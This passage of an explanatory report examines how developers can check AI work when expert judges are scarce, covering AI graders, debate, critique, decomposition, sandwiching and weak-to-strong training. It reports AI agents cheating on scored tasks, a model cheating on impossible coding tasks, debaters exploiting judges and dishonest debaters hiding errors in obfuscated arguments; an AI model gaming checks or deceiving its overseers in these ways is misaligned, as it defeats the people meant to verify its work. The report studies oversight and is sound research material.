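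The share of passed proofs that are wrong would rise on harder problems, because fewer of the attempts are valid. About a third of the olympiad attempts deserved to pass, and the three-vote rule wrongly passed about 7% of the rest. Suppose the same panel, with the same error rates, marks 1,000 attempts at research problems and only 100 are valid. It would pass about 78 valid proofs and 61 invalid ones, so 44% of its passes would be wrong.

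That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the panel would be just as accurate on research problems. An open problem has no known correct solution to show the judges. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues (2026) in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted mistakes, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lose a certain number of marks out of seven. Two people independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, and 20 AI models then tried to grade them.

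The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two sets of marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure squares the gap between marks, so a gap of four counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The two human graders scored 0.76, higher than any of the models. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

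Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by having a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which argument is fairest. This raised kappa by 26.4% over the best earlier method. But the test covered only six problems, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than those a model makes by itself.

AI judges may be most useful for finding specific faults. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, with no certificate. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A specialist can check a reported error on a particular page much faster than the whole draft. But if the models had found nothing, the specialist still wouldn't have known whether the proof was right.

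### Models that prefer their own work

An AI judge's errors are more harmful when it favours the kind of output that the model in training produces. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It graded the outputs by hand, and on every task, all six models fell short of the standard it expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

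This test used current models, so the problem isn't limited to the older judges. If a developer used such a model to choose between a human analysis and an AI one, it could pick the worse one. Training on those choices would reward outputs for resembling the judge's own, so the judge would give higher scores even if the work got no better.

Automatic scores can also hide differences that experts notice. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But Fable averaged 17 percentage points more than Astra on Epoch's tasks when they were graded by hand. The best model in the study by Baig and colleagues fell well short of experienced researchers on research proposals, which can't be judged on correctness alone.

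### The sample that earned the trust

Developers trust an AI judge because it agreed with experts on a sample of work. The system therefore still depends on experts, even if they never see the outputs the judge grades afterwards. That agreement is evidence about the models and tasks in the sample, so it may not hold as models and tasks change.

Suppose an AI judge catches 95% of proofs that rely on an invented lemma but only 40% of those that misapply a true theorem. In the sample, 90% of the wrong proofs have invented lemmas, so the judge catches about 90% of wrong proofs overall. A year later, a better model seldom invents lemmas, and 80% of its wrong proofs misapply true theorems. The same judge now catches only 51% of wrong proofs. Its score on the old sample is still about 90%, so the developer won't learn of the drop unless experts grade some new proofs.

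Replacing the judge with a newer model doesn't solve this. The developer still needs expert grades to find out whether the new judge is better, and if the old sample is public, the new judge may have been trained on the answers. If a second AI judge checks the first, the developer has to find out whether the second is reliable, and both may miss the same errors.

Keeping the sample fresh takes a lot of expert time on frontier tasks. At First Proof's 12 hours per proof, grading 200 new proofs would take 2,400 hours. The thirty specialists in the earlier example would need 16 weeks, and by then the developer may have a new model. An AI judge can use those 2,400 hours of grading to support millions of verdicts, but the developer has to keep paying experts to grade new samples.

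A Lean certificate doesn't become less reliable in this way. Lean's kernel applies the same rules whichever model wrote the proof, so a more persuasive model gains no advantage. The table therefore separates tasks with a formal check from those where a machine can only estimate whether the answer is right.

| Task | What a machine can settle | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a vetted statement in Mathlib | Whether the proof is correct | Importance, credit and explanation |
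| Theorem that needs new definitions | Whether the proof follows from those definitions | Whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend |
| Research proof with no certificate | Nothing for certain, though AI judges can point out likely errors | Whether the proof is correct |
| Olympiad or university proof with a correct solution to compare | Most pass or fail decisions, with some errors | Borderline marks and regular checks of the judge |
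| Change to a large codebase | Whether it passes the tests | Untested behaviour, fit with the design and ease of maintenance |
| Analysis of existing scientific data | Whether the calculations run and match a known answer | Choice of method, and conclusions with no answer key |
| Untested scientific hypothesis | Very little before the experiment | Whether it is worth testing, and how |
| Research proposal | Very little so far | Whether the question matters and the plan is sensible |

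## How do oversight methods that rely on expert judges fare when experts are few?

No program can determine whether a research proposal is sensible, or whether a redesigned codebase will cause trouble in a year. Scalable oversight methods leave such judgments to people but are meant to make each one quicker or easier, with AI help or a structured procedure.

An AI can produce more work than people have time to understand, even if a person could eventually understand any piece of it. Oversight methods then aim to get a better judgment for each hour of human time. The blog post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this more ordinary case matters more than the one researchers often use to justify these methods, in which no human could ever understand the AI's work.

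OpenAI's 372 results fit this description. A method that cut the expert time per result from 30 hours to three would let the thirty specialists in the earlier example referee them all in under two months instead of 74 weeks. Delay can be a problem even when each judgment takes little expert time, because an AI agent that needs a person's approval for a risky action may sit idle until someone responds.

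### Checking an AI's criticisms

In the simplest method, critique, an AI model lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. Confirming that a particular line of code is wrong is usually easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's suggestions could help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People found about 50% more flaws with the suggestions, but the work took them just as long. The researchers also found signs that models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed but not explain the flaw.

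In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should mention. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed such code, taking about 50 minutes per review.

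CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote short reviews, and some didn't know the software library in question. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

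Both models are long out of date, and a current one would find more. The expert time that critique saves also depends on how much of the work is wrong. Suppose a specialist needs ten hours to read a proof and one hour to check a critic's list of possible errors, and the critic finds a fatal error in 80% of wrong proofs. The specialist rejects those proofs after an hour and reads the rest in full.

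| Share of proofs that are wrong | Average expert time per proof |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours |
| 50% | 7 hours |
| 90% | 3.8 hours |

The critic saves the specialist time only on wrong proofs, because checking its list adds an hour to the review of a correct one. The specialist could save much more time by accepting every proof in which the critic found no fatal error. But if half of all proofs were wrong, one in six of the accepted proofs would be wrong, and if 90% were wrong, nearly two-thirds of the accepted proofs would be.

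This calculation optimistically assumes that the specialist always recognises a real error when the critic points to it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, if 20 of 100 assessments were wrong, experts would catch about nine of them and object to eight correct ones. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to notice a problem.

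Expert judges sometimes lack the specialized knowledge needed to assess a criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One of them found three criticisms of the same paper reasonable but admitted to being "not an expert in this analysis procedure", so a developer who treated those three judgments as expert verdicts would be relying on guesses.

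AI critics find things that people miss. When the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews of submitted papers, some people surveyed for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) valued them for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked. Others complained of nitpicking and misreadings of the papers. An expert has to read each trivial or mistaken objection before dismissing it, which reduces the time saved.

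Experts may also trust the AI too little for it to save them any time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with subject knowledge oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's.

### Do people with AI help beat the AI?

Even when an AI judges better than the people available, a developer may still have reason to pay for human judgment. People and AI systems make different mistakes, so a good combination of the two could be more accurate than either, an idea known as human–AI complementarity.

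*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI rater with people recruited online on a fact-checking task. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that answer. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people recruited online.

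The researchers then used the people's verdicts only for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. When people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, it rose to 91.3%.

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence worked no better than showing the evidence alone, and they tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The evidence itself helped only at first. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. By then, the evidence made no detectable difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

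Sending only uncertain cases to people could save a lot of expert time. About one sentence in seven needed a human verdict, so if the method worked equally well on research proofs, the same specialists could cover almost seven times as many proofs. But the AI made about 236 mistakes on the whole set, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was high enough that its verdict stood without human review.

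Later attempts on other tasks have done less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgment gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items, which left little room for improvement.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including possible deception by an AI and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. They took the most common answer of three people, which was right on 62.5% of items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. A perfect rule for deciding whom to believe would do much better:

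P(AI right) + P(AI wrong and people right) = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The researchers couldn't find such a rule. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone. The models' confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

Giving people AI help made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. They did better on the items that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the loss.

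These raters were not specialists, and the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. Specialists may also defer less. But the result suggests that an expert's verdict is most useful when the expert hasn't yet seen the AI's. Jain and colleagues mention earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. For a research proof, committing first would mean doing the ten-hour reading that the AI's help is supposed to reduce.

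### Splitting the work into parts

Decomposition divides one large judgment into many small ones. For example, a probabilist could check one lemma of a long proof while a geometer checks another.

Splitting the work into parts may not reduce the total reading time, since fifty parts at 12 minutes each still take ten hours. But if ten people each read five parts, they could reach a verdict in an hour. Some parts may also be routine enough for a doctoral student, which leaves the scarcest specialists free for the rest.

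Small errors add up, however. If the judges are right about each part with probability p and their errors are independent, they are right about all n parts with probability pⁿ. With 50 parts and 99% accuracy on each, they would be right about all of them 61% of the time. To be right about all 50 parts 95% of the time, they would need to be 99.9% accurate on each.

The parts also depend on one another. A lemma might hold only for finite graphs, and a later step might apply it to an infinite one. The people who checked the lemma and the later step could each be satisfied with their own part. Someone who understands the whole argument has to check how the parts fit together.

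In recursive reward modelling, developers use people's judgments on small tasks to train AI assistants, which then help people judge bigger tasks. An assistant that can find gaps in the proof of a lemma might help a specialist judge a whole proof, and those judgments could train an assistant for longer proofs. Experts take part at every level, but the assistants make their judging easier. Mistakes at early levels can spread to later ones. If the experts who trained the first assistant overlooked misapplied theorems, the assistant may overlook them too, and so may everyone who relies on it.

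Zhou and colleagues show that decomposition can work well for planning a website. Their system divides the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks a few options, or says that they don't know or don't care, and the system adjusts the remaining questions. With GPT-5, the finished requirements covered 67% of what simulated users wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. These decisions needed no specialist because they were about what users wanted from their own websites, but preferences can't settle whether a lemma is true.

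### One step out of a thousand

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This could save a lot of expert time, because the judge may need to examine only the point the two sides still dispute at the end.

Suppose one AI presents an argument with 1,000 steps and another says that it contains a mistake. The defender states what the argument has established by step 500. If the challenger disputes that statement, the mistake must be in the first 500 steps, and if the challenger accepts it, the mistake must come later. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after about ten rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024) only one step is left for the judge to check. At a minute per step, the judge spends one minute checking instead of nearly 17 hours reading the whole argument.

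Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a precise version of this. One debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has s operations, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge reads enough bits to identify the disputed operation, plus three bits for its result and two inputs. The number of bits needed to identify the operation grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so for a computation with about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits in total. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find a mistake if there is one.

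*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI writes a large change to some software and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result. The coder traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to find out which version the company runs.

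Almost any engineer at the company could do that, so debate can reduce both the skill and the time a judge needs. But the judge needs a way to settle the final point. A debate about removing the two-second wait from the billing software would help only if one of the AIs raised the question of why the wait was there and the judge could reach the engineer who remembered.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

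Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose it bases its case on 1,000 statements, one of which is false, and each statement would take a month of computing to check. The honest debater may have good grounds for thinking the conclusion is wrong but no idea which statement to challenge. If it picks one at random, it has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one and losing the debate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

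One solution is to make debaters write an argument so complete that a person could judge every part of it. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover–estimator debate. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden mistake. If neither side can find it, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show which probabilities are wrong. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using a comparable amount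 of computing.

Some correct arguments also lose. The prover can be sure of winning only if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. A long proof can fail this condition. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 necessary steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole proof has a probability of only about 37%. An argument supported by many overlapping tests does better, because its conclusion can remain probable even if each test is somewhat doubtful. The rules therefore protect a developer from bad work but also reject some good work, unless the prover can find a more robust argument for it.

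This result is theoretical, and checking it also required experts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments with people give debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 non-experts, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

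After a debate, individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the accuracy of groups whose members cast weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. The judges started from a low baseline because the study was designed so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. But guessing would give 50%, so even after a debate an individual judge was a weak substitute for a specialist.

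Carro and colleagues describe earlier results on debate as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when the judge and debaters had the same information. Fact-checkers in a study by Jain and colleagues also did no better when they saw opposing AI arguments. Results from debate training are mixed too. In one recent experiment, it reduced a model's tendency to exploit its reward, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

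Stronger AI makes the judge's job harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. Developers don't seem to depend on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

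### Ruling out one wrong answer

Yin and colleagues ask even less of each expert. Each specialist rules out only a single wrong answer, and the method uses these judgments to estimate how often a model is right.

Suppose each question has K possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, with every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out. A model that answers incorrectly has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, so there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it chose the one that the specialist ruled out. If q is the share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out answer, then

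q = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With four options, a model that chooses the ruled-out answer 10% of the time is right 70% of the time, and calculating this doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field, so that each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the full answer. If they say no, that rules out only their field, as when a cardiologist says that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

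Each ruled-out answer carries less information than a correct one, so the developer needs more of them. For an equally precise estimate, the number goes up by a factor of

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, a developer needs about 3.9 times as many labels if experts rule out one wrong answer instead of finding the right one. This therefore saves expert time only if ruling out an answer takes less than about a quarter as long as finding the right one. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the developer would need 71 times as many labels.

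The experiments match the theory. On questions from medical licensing examinations, 300 ruled-out answers per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On GPQA, 120 per run gave an average of 59.2%, compared with 59.5% from the full key, but a single run could easily be off by nine points. Sorting Japanese company reports into 16 industries was much harder. The estimate was 11%, compared with 19% from ordinary labels, and the typical error was 16 points. Adding a few ordinary labels made the estimates steadier. Yin and colleagues also used their estimates to choose among automatically designed AI agents, and the chosen agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

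No specialists took part in these experiments, because the researchers generated the ruled-out answers from existing answer keys. Real specialists would sometimes be unsure or wrong. The formula multiplies q by K − 1, so with 16 options an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by 15 points.

The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a research proof doesn't have. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt it to some open-ended work. When software fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component could say whether it caused the failure. Even then, the formula gives only the model's average accuracy, so a developer who learns that a model is right 70% of the time still doesn't know which of its answers to use.

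### Testing a method takes experts too

A developer needs evidence that an oversight method is effective before relying on it for work that nobody can check. Researchers usually get this evidence from sandwiching, in which they test the method on a task where the model knows more than non-experts but experts can still reliably judge it. Non-experts use the method to supervise the model, and the researchers compare the results with experts' answers. If the method brings non-experts close to the experts' standard, it might also help experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

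Bowman and colleagues (2022) got encouraging results in an early sandwiching experiment, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had less success in the two studies they report in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, talked to an AI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions each person saw. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

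Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no difference.

The other study gave people more time and better resources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Neither group improved on GPT-4's answers, although together they did about 1,700 hours of research if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

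The research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had more than one exchange with the model. People may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, so it will help less as models answer more questions correctly.

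All of these studies needed experts. For the 2025 studies, an expert wrote the Lojban questions, and specialists in law and medicine helped with the others and verified the answers. A sandwiching test on research mathematics would need far more expert time. Grading 200 proofs for the comparison would again take 2,400 hours from the same experts whose time the method is supposed to save. If experts can't reliably judge the work either, as with Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture, the researchers have nothing to compare the non-experts' verdicts with.

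Testing still costs much less than training, and researchers can use the same answers to test several methods. They can also replace some of the people with models. Zhou and colleagues used one language model to imitate non-expert users and another to grade the results, after checking both against people. This saves time, but a model imitating a user may not share real people's biases, which were the main problem in the studies by Recchia and colleagues.

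### When experts share the same mistake

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that some research tasks would be hard to oversee with any of these methods. The paper concerns plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents' work would contribute to an overall judgment of whether the next AI model is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

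The paper raises a concern about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Whole fields have made such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, so another physicist brought in as a referee would probably have agreed with them.

Dividing such a task into parts leaves some parts that are still hard to judge. For example, one part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small, specially built model reveals about a much larger one, and specialists could disagree about that no matter how much time they had. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

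Combining the results of separate parts is also difficult. Suppose ten studies find no sign of a problem in a new model, and each had a 50% chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all miss the problem if that theory were wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten missed the problem is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate usually breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, and that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

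Training AI agents to win reviewers' approval can make these errors harder to see, and agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The argument is weaker for work whose errors eventually show up in practice. An experiment can refute a mistaken theory in chemistry, and users will notice if a program pays refunds twice. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing has corrected many scientific errors, but they think alignment research can't count on this, because an AI that people wrongly believed to be safe could do serious harm before anyone noticed. They suggest choosing and training judges more carefully and having them deliberate in a structured way, though they doubt this would be enough.

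If they are right, cheaper judgments wouldn't solve the problem for tasks of this kind, because every specialist in the field might approve the model based on the same mistaken theory.

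## How can a small number of expert judgments be made to suffice?

Developers may not need to train models on expert judgments of the hardest tasks. People can judge university-level proofs fairly quickly, and a model trained on those judgments might also get better at research proofs. Experts would then only have to check whether the model had improved on research proofs, which takes far fewer judgments than training does.

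### Training on tasks people can judge

Easy-to-hard generalisation is improvement on hard tasks that comes from training on easier ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on questions with known answers, from primary-school science to college physics. They gave a language model either easy or hard examples to learn from, then tested it on hard questions. They also tested the model with no examples and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones supplied:

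share of gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's score on the hard questions. If the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

The share was usually between 70% and 100%. In many of the tests, the researchers put only eight or ten solved questions in the model's prompt, far too few to teach college physics. They concluded that easy examples mostly draw out knowledge the model had already gained from predicting text.

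Easy examples can even be the better choice. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, easy labels gave better results for the same money more often than not. Easy labels also did better when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. The gap between easy and hard examples is much larger in frontier mathematics, where a First Proof solution took about 16 times as much expert time as a university-level proof.

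The distance between the training and test questions mattered, though. For college science, eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade questions 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training mainly helped with questions of similar difficulty. When the difficulty gap was large, the trained models sometimes did worse than untrained ones.

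The two results may differ because the studies measured easiness differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how well thousands of AI models had answered them, and found that this ranking matched human measures poorly. Questions that are easy for people therefore probably include many that are hard for models. This is encouraging for developers, who need tasks that people can judge easily, whether or not those tasks are easy for models.

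The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), which used problems about networks of nodes and edges, this kind of imitation was the only method that didn't help with networks larger than those in training. Reinforcement learning helped most. But ordinary training transferred almost nothing to problems presented in a different representation, which may matter here because a research proof differs from a homework exercise in form as well as difficulty.

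Some models also learn more than others from limited training signals. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on scarce examples or unreliable rewards. In the models that generalised, reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly levelled off had mostly memorised the examples. A developer can watch for this early plateau without any expert labels.

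### A small model teaching a large one

People may also have to supervise tasks on which their own judgments are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the small model's score and the score the large model would have reached with correct labels.

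On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It would have recovered none of the gap if it had copied the weaker model. The recovered share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels.

The method did badly on the task closest to human feedback, training a reward model on ChatGPT's preference data, where the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the teacher was much weaker, the large model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Leike, a co-author, took this as some evidence that human feedback will not scale to models that outperform their judges, but cautioned that people differ from small language models.

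Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem could be harder than their experiments. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may imitate human mistakes more easily than it imitates a small model's. Its training text also contains human-level answers to the tasks in these experiments, but nobody has written superhuman answers for it to learn from.

Later results are mixed. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used the model's own labels, chosen so that each was easy to predict from the others. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where expert judgments are hardest to obtain.

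Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to find better weak-to-strong methods. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

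A server scored each of the agents' ideas against known answers, an advantage that a developer with a frontier task would lack. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and instructed the large model to choose that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

A good score on one dataset can also fail to carry over to another. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained large reward models on labels from weaker models, then tested them on preference data from other sources. One model beat its teacher by about 1.5 percentage points on the kind of data it was trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another dataset about harmful responses. Gains transferred more consistently when the researchers kept the large model's internal representations close to their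 original state, though one model still did worse than its teacher on new data.

### Tasks with no answer key

All these experiments used tasks with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to calculate the scores. Bowkis and colleagues explain why this is a problem. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether other AI systems are honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the model learns the wrong thing. To find out whether the training worked, somebody would have to judge the experiments the model designs, which nobody could do well in the first place.

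The same could happen with proofs. In university-level proofs, a confident reference to a standard theorem is nearly always correct. A model trained on judgments of such proofs could learn to recognise valid arguments, or it could learn to favour confident references. Its score on every university-level test would be almost the same either way. Its verdicts on research proofs that misapply theorems would differ, but the developer can't see the difference without experts to judge those proofs.

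*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets designed to expose failures of this kind. It tests easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels, mostly on Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

Many methods detected whatever was most prominent in the text instead of what the researchers were looking for. When they were used to classify political statements as true or false, almost all of them gave results that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Telling the model that a character agreed with a particular solution to a mathematics problem cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

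Most methods also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when nearly all the training examples were safe. The exception was an easy-to-hard method trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with the smaller model.

The methods' confidence was about as high on questions of political opinion, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic. A developer who used that confidence to decide which research questions to send to experts would miss many that needed expert judgment.

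Behaviour can also change when a task becomes too hard for the model. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. They suggest testing transfer on research projects finished after the model's training cutoff, much as *SciPredict* did with experiments. That brings the tests closer to real research, but experts still have to check a sample of the work that nobody has judged.

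### Experts as auditors

Suppose a model has produced thousands of outputs and experts check n of them, chosen at random. If a fraction p of all the outputs is wrong, the chance that the sample contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If experts check n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 outputs, that limit is about 1%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

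The table shows how much expert time several bounds require. It assumes that a short answer takes five minutes, that a research proof takes 12 hours, as in First Proof, and that thirty specialists each give five hours a week.

| Upper bound on error rate | Error-free outputs needed | Time for short answers | Time for research proofs | Weeks for the thirty specialists to check the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
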